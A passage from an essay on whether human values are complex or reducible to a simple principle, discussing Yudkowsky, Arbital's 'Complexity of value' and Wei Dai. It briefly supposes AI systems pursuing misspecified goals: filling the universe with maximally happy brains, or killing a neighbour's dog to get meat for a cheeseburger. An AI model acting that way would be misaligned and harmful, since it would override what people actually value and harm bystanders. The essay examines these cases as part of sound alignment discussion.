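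Ruthenis describes another kind of pruning. A psychopath loves money and power and would also get a slight thrill from killing someone in public. The thrill is always too weak to outweigh the money and power he would lose, so he can save effort by getting rid of the urge. This simplifies his values and leaves his behaviour unchanged. If the thrill sometimes outweighed those losses, he would have to keep the urge. Pruning to save effort can therefore remove some values without organising the rest into a theory.

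### Yudkowsky's case for complicated values

Yudkowsky has done as much as anyone to popularize coherence arguments, but he firmly rejects the idea that values reduce to a few simple principles. In *Fake Utility Functions*, he complains about people who think they have found the one great moral principle, or the one simple goal that would make a superintelligent machine safe.

He thinks he may have encouraged them by using the word "supergoal" for whatever an AI is trying to achieve. He meant a goal from which lesser goals are derived, but some people looked for a goal that would override everything else.

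He objects that a utility function can contain any number of terms. He thinks human values contain many, and that evolution gave them to us separately. A mother, for example, doesn't deduce from a more basic aim that she should love her daughter.

People suggested several principles to Yudkowsky, including that an AI should maximize complexity. When he asked what would happen to mothers' love for their children, they said the AI would encourage it because the relationship between parent and child is so complex. Yudkowsky replies that an AI looking for complexity wouldn't stop at that relationship if it could find something more complex.

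He also thinks the answer reveals what these people care about. If only complexity mattered to them, they would say that a mother's love is good only because it is complex, and that we shouldn't value it if it became simpler. Instead, they recommend complexity by pointing out that mothers would still love their children.

This suggests testing anyone who claims to have replaced many values with one by asking whether she would give up the old values wherever the new one didn't support them. Many people would fail, but a sincere utilitarian who lies whenever it increases happiness would pass. The test can therefore identify people who only think they have reduced their values to one, but it can't show that nobody has.

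### What the complexity claim covers

Arbital's *Complexity of value* develops the view in more detail. It begins with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It argues that we can't drop freedom from the list just because freedom makes people happy, since a powerful AI that cared only about happiness would find more efficient ways to produce it, such as filling the universe with brains set to maximum happiness.

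If we object to the brains, the AI might offer people a pleasant simulated world, and we would have to explain that we want our relationships to be real. It would then need to know what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI couldn't have worked out from the previous ones.

According to Arbital, omitting a small part of such a description could ruin the result. For example, an AI might learn everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to enjoy it.

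The article also uses a counting argument to claim that we should expect attempts to reduce human values to a neat principle to fail, because fewer than one in a trillion trillion strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened by even ten bytes. This argument has the same weakness as the count of shuffled decks. The conversation about happiness is better evidence because it concerns values people actually have.

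Another argument contrasts values with factual reasoning. Evolution selected our ancestors for solving problems such as where to find fruit and which snakes to avoid, and their descendants used the same brains to discover general relativity. According to Arbital, this was possible because finding the truth has a simple core, roughly to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Values have no such core, on this view, so an AI that behaves well in several kinds of situation may still go wrong in a new one. Someone could accept this and still think the four axioms are a simple core for making choices, because the axioms don't determine what an agent should want.

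The claim that values are complex has limits too. In principle, a very short program might rerun evolution until it produced a species much like us, then output that species' values. But it would need an impractical amount of computing power and would create billions of beings along the way. Arbital therefore restricts the claim to methods that people could acceptably use. It also excludes instructions such as "find out what humans value and do that", which are short only because the details still have to be found in humans.

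### Whether reflection would simplify them

Wei Dai doubted that any of this shows what we *really* want. The evidence concerns the values people have now, and we would gladly lose some of the complexity in our heads, such as how easily some people become addicted to gambling. Someone who reflected for long enough might discard much of his morality too. Calling that a mistake would require an argument that the discarded parts were among his real values, and Wei Dai thought the argument from evolution didn't provide one.

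One participant in the discussion answered that simple values are very unlikely from the start. A brain holds an enormous amount of information, and expecting it all to add up to a simple goal is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner in a grid. But reflection isn't random, and a person who likes tidy theories may keep revising his values until they are tidy.

Another participant gave the everyday example of asking a machine for a cheeseburger without wanting it to kill the neighbour's dog for meat. The machine seems to need a lot of information about what people care about. Wei Dai suggested that it might manage with a simple rule against affecting anything outside a certain area, except by delivering the cheeseburger. He added that describing what he ultimately wants might take less information than telling a machine how to solve one problem without affecting the rest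 of the world.

Arbital partly agrees with him, accepting that nobody can establish for certain that the right values are complex without first settling what makes values right. One candidate is reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. Some people might reach it with a single principle and others with a list as long as Frankena's, and both could have coherent preferences.

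Whether our considered values are simple affects what AI researchers should try to do. If they are simple, researchers might discover them within a few decades and program them directly into a machine, a plan that is hopeless if they are complicated. One participant thought the distinction made little practical difference for now, because until we know which simple values are right, we could only give a machine what we currently know about our values, which is complicated. Wei Dai replied that a chance of finding a simple answer would still be a reason to look for one.
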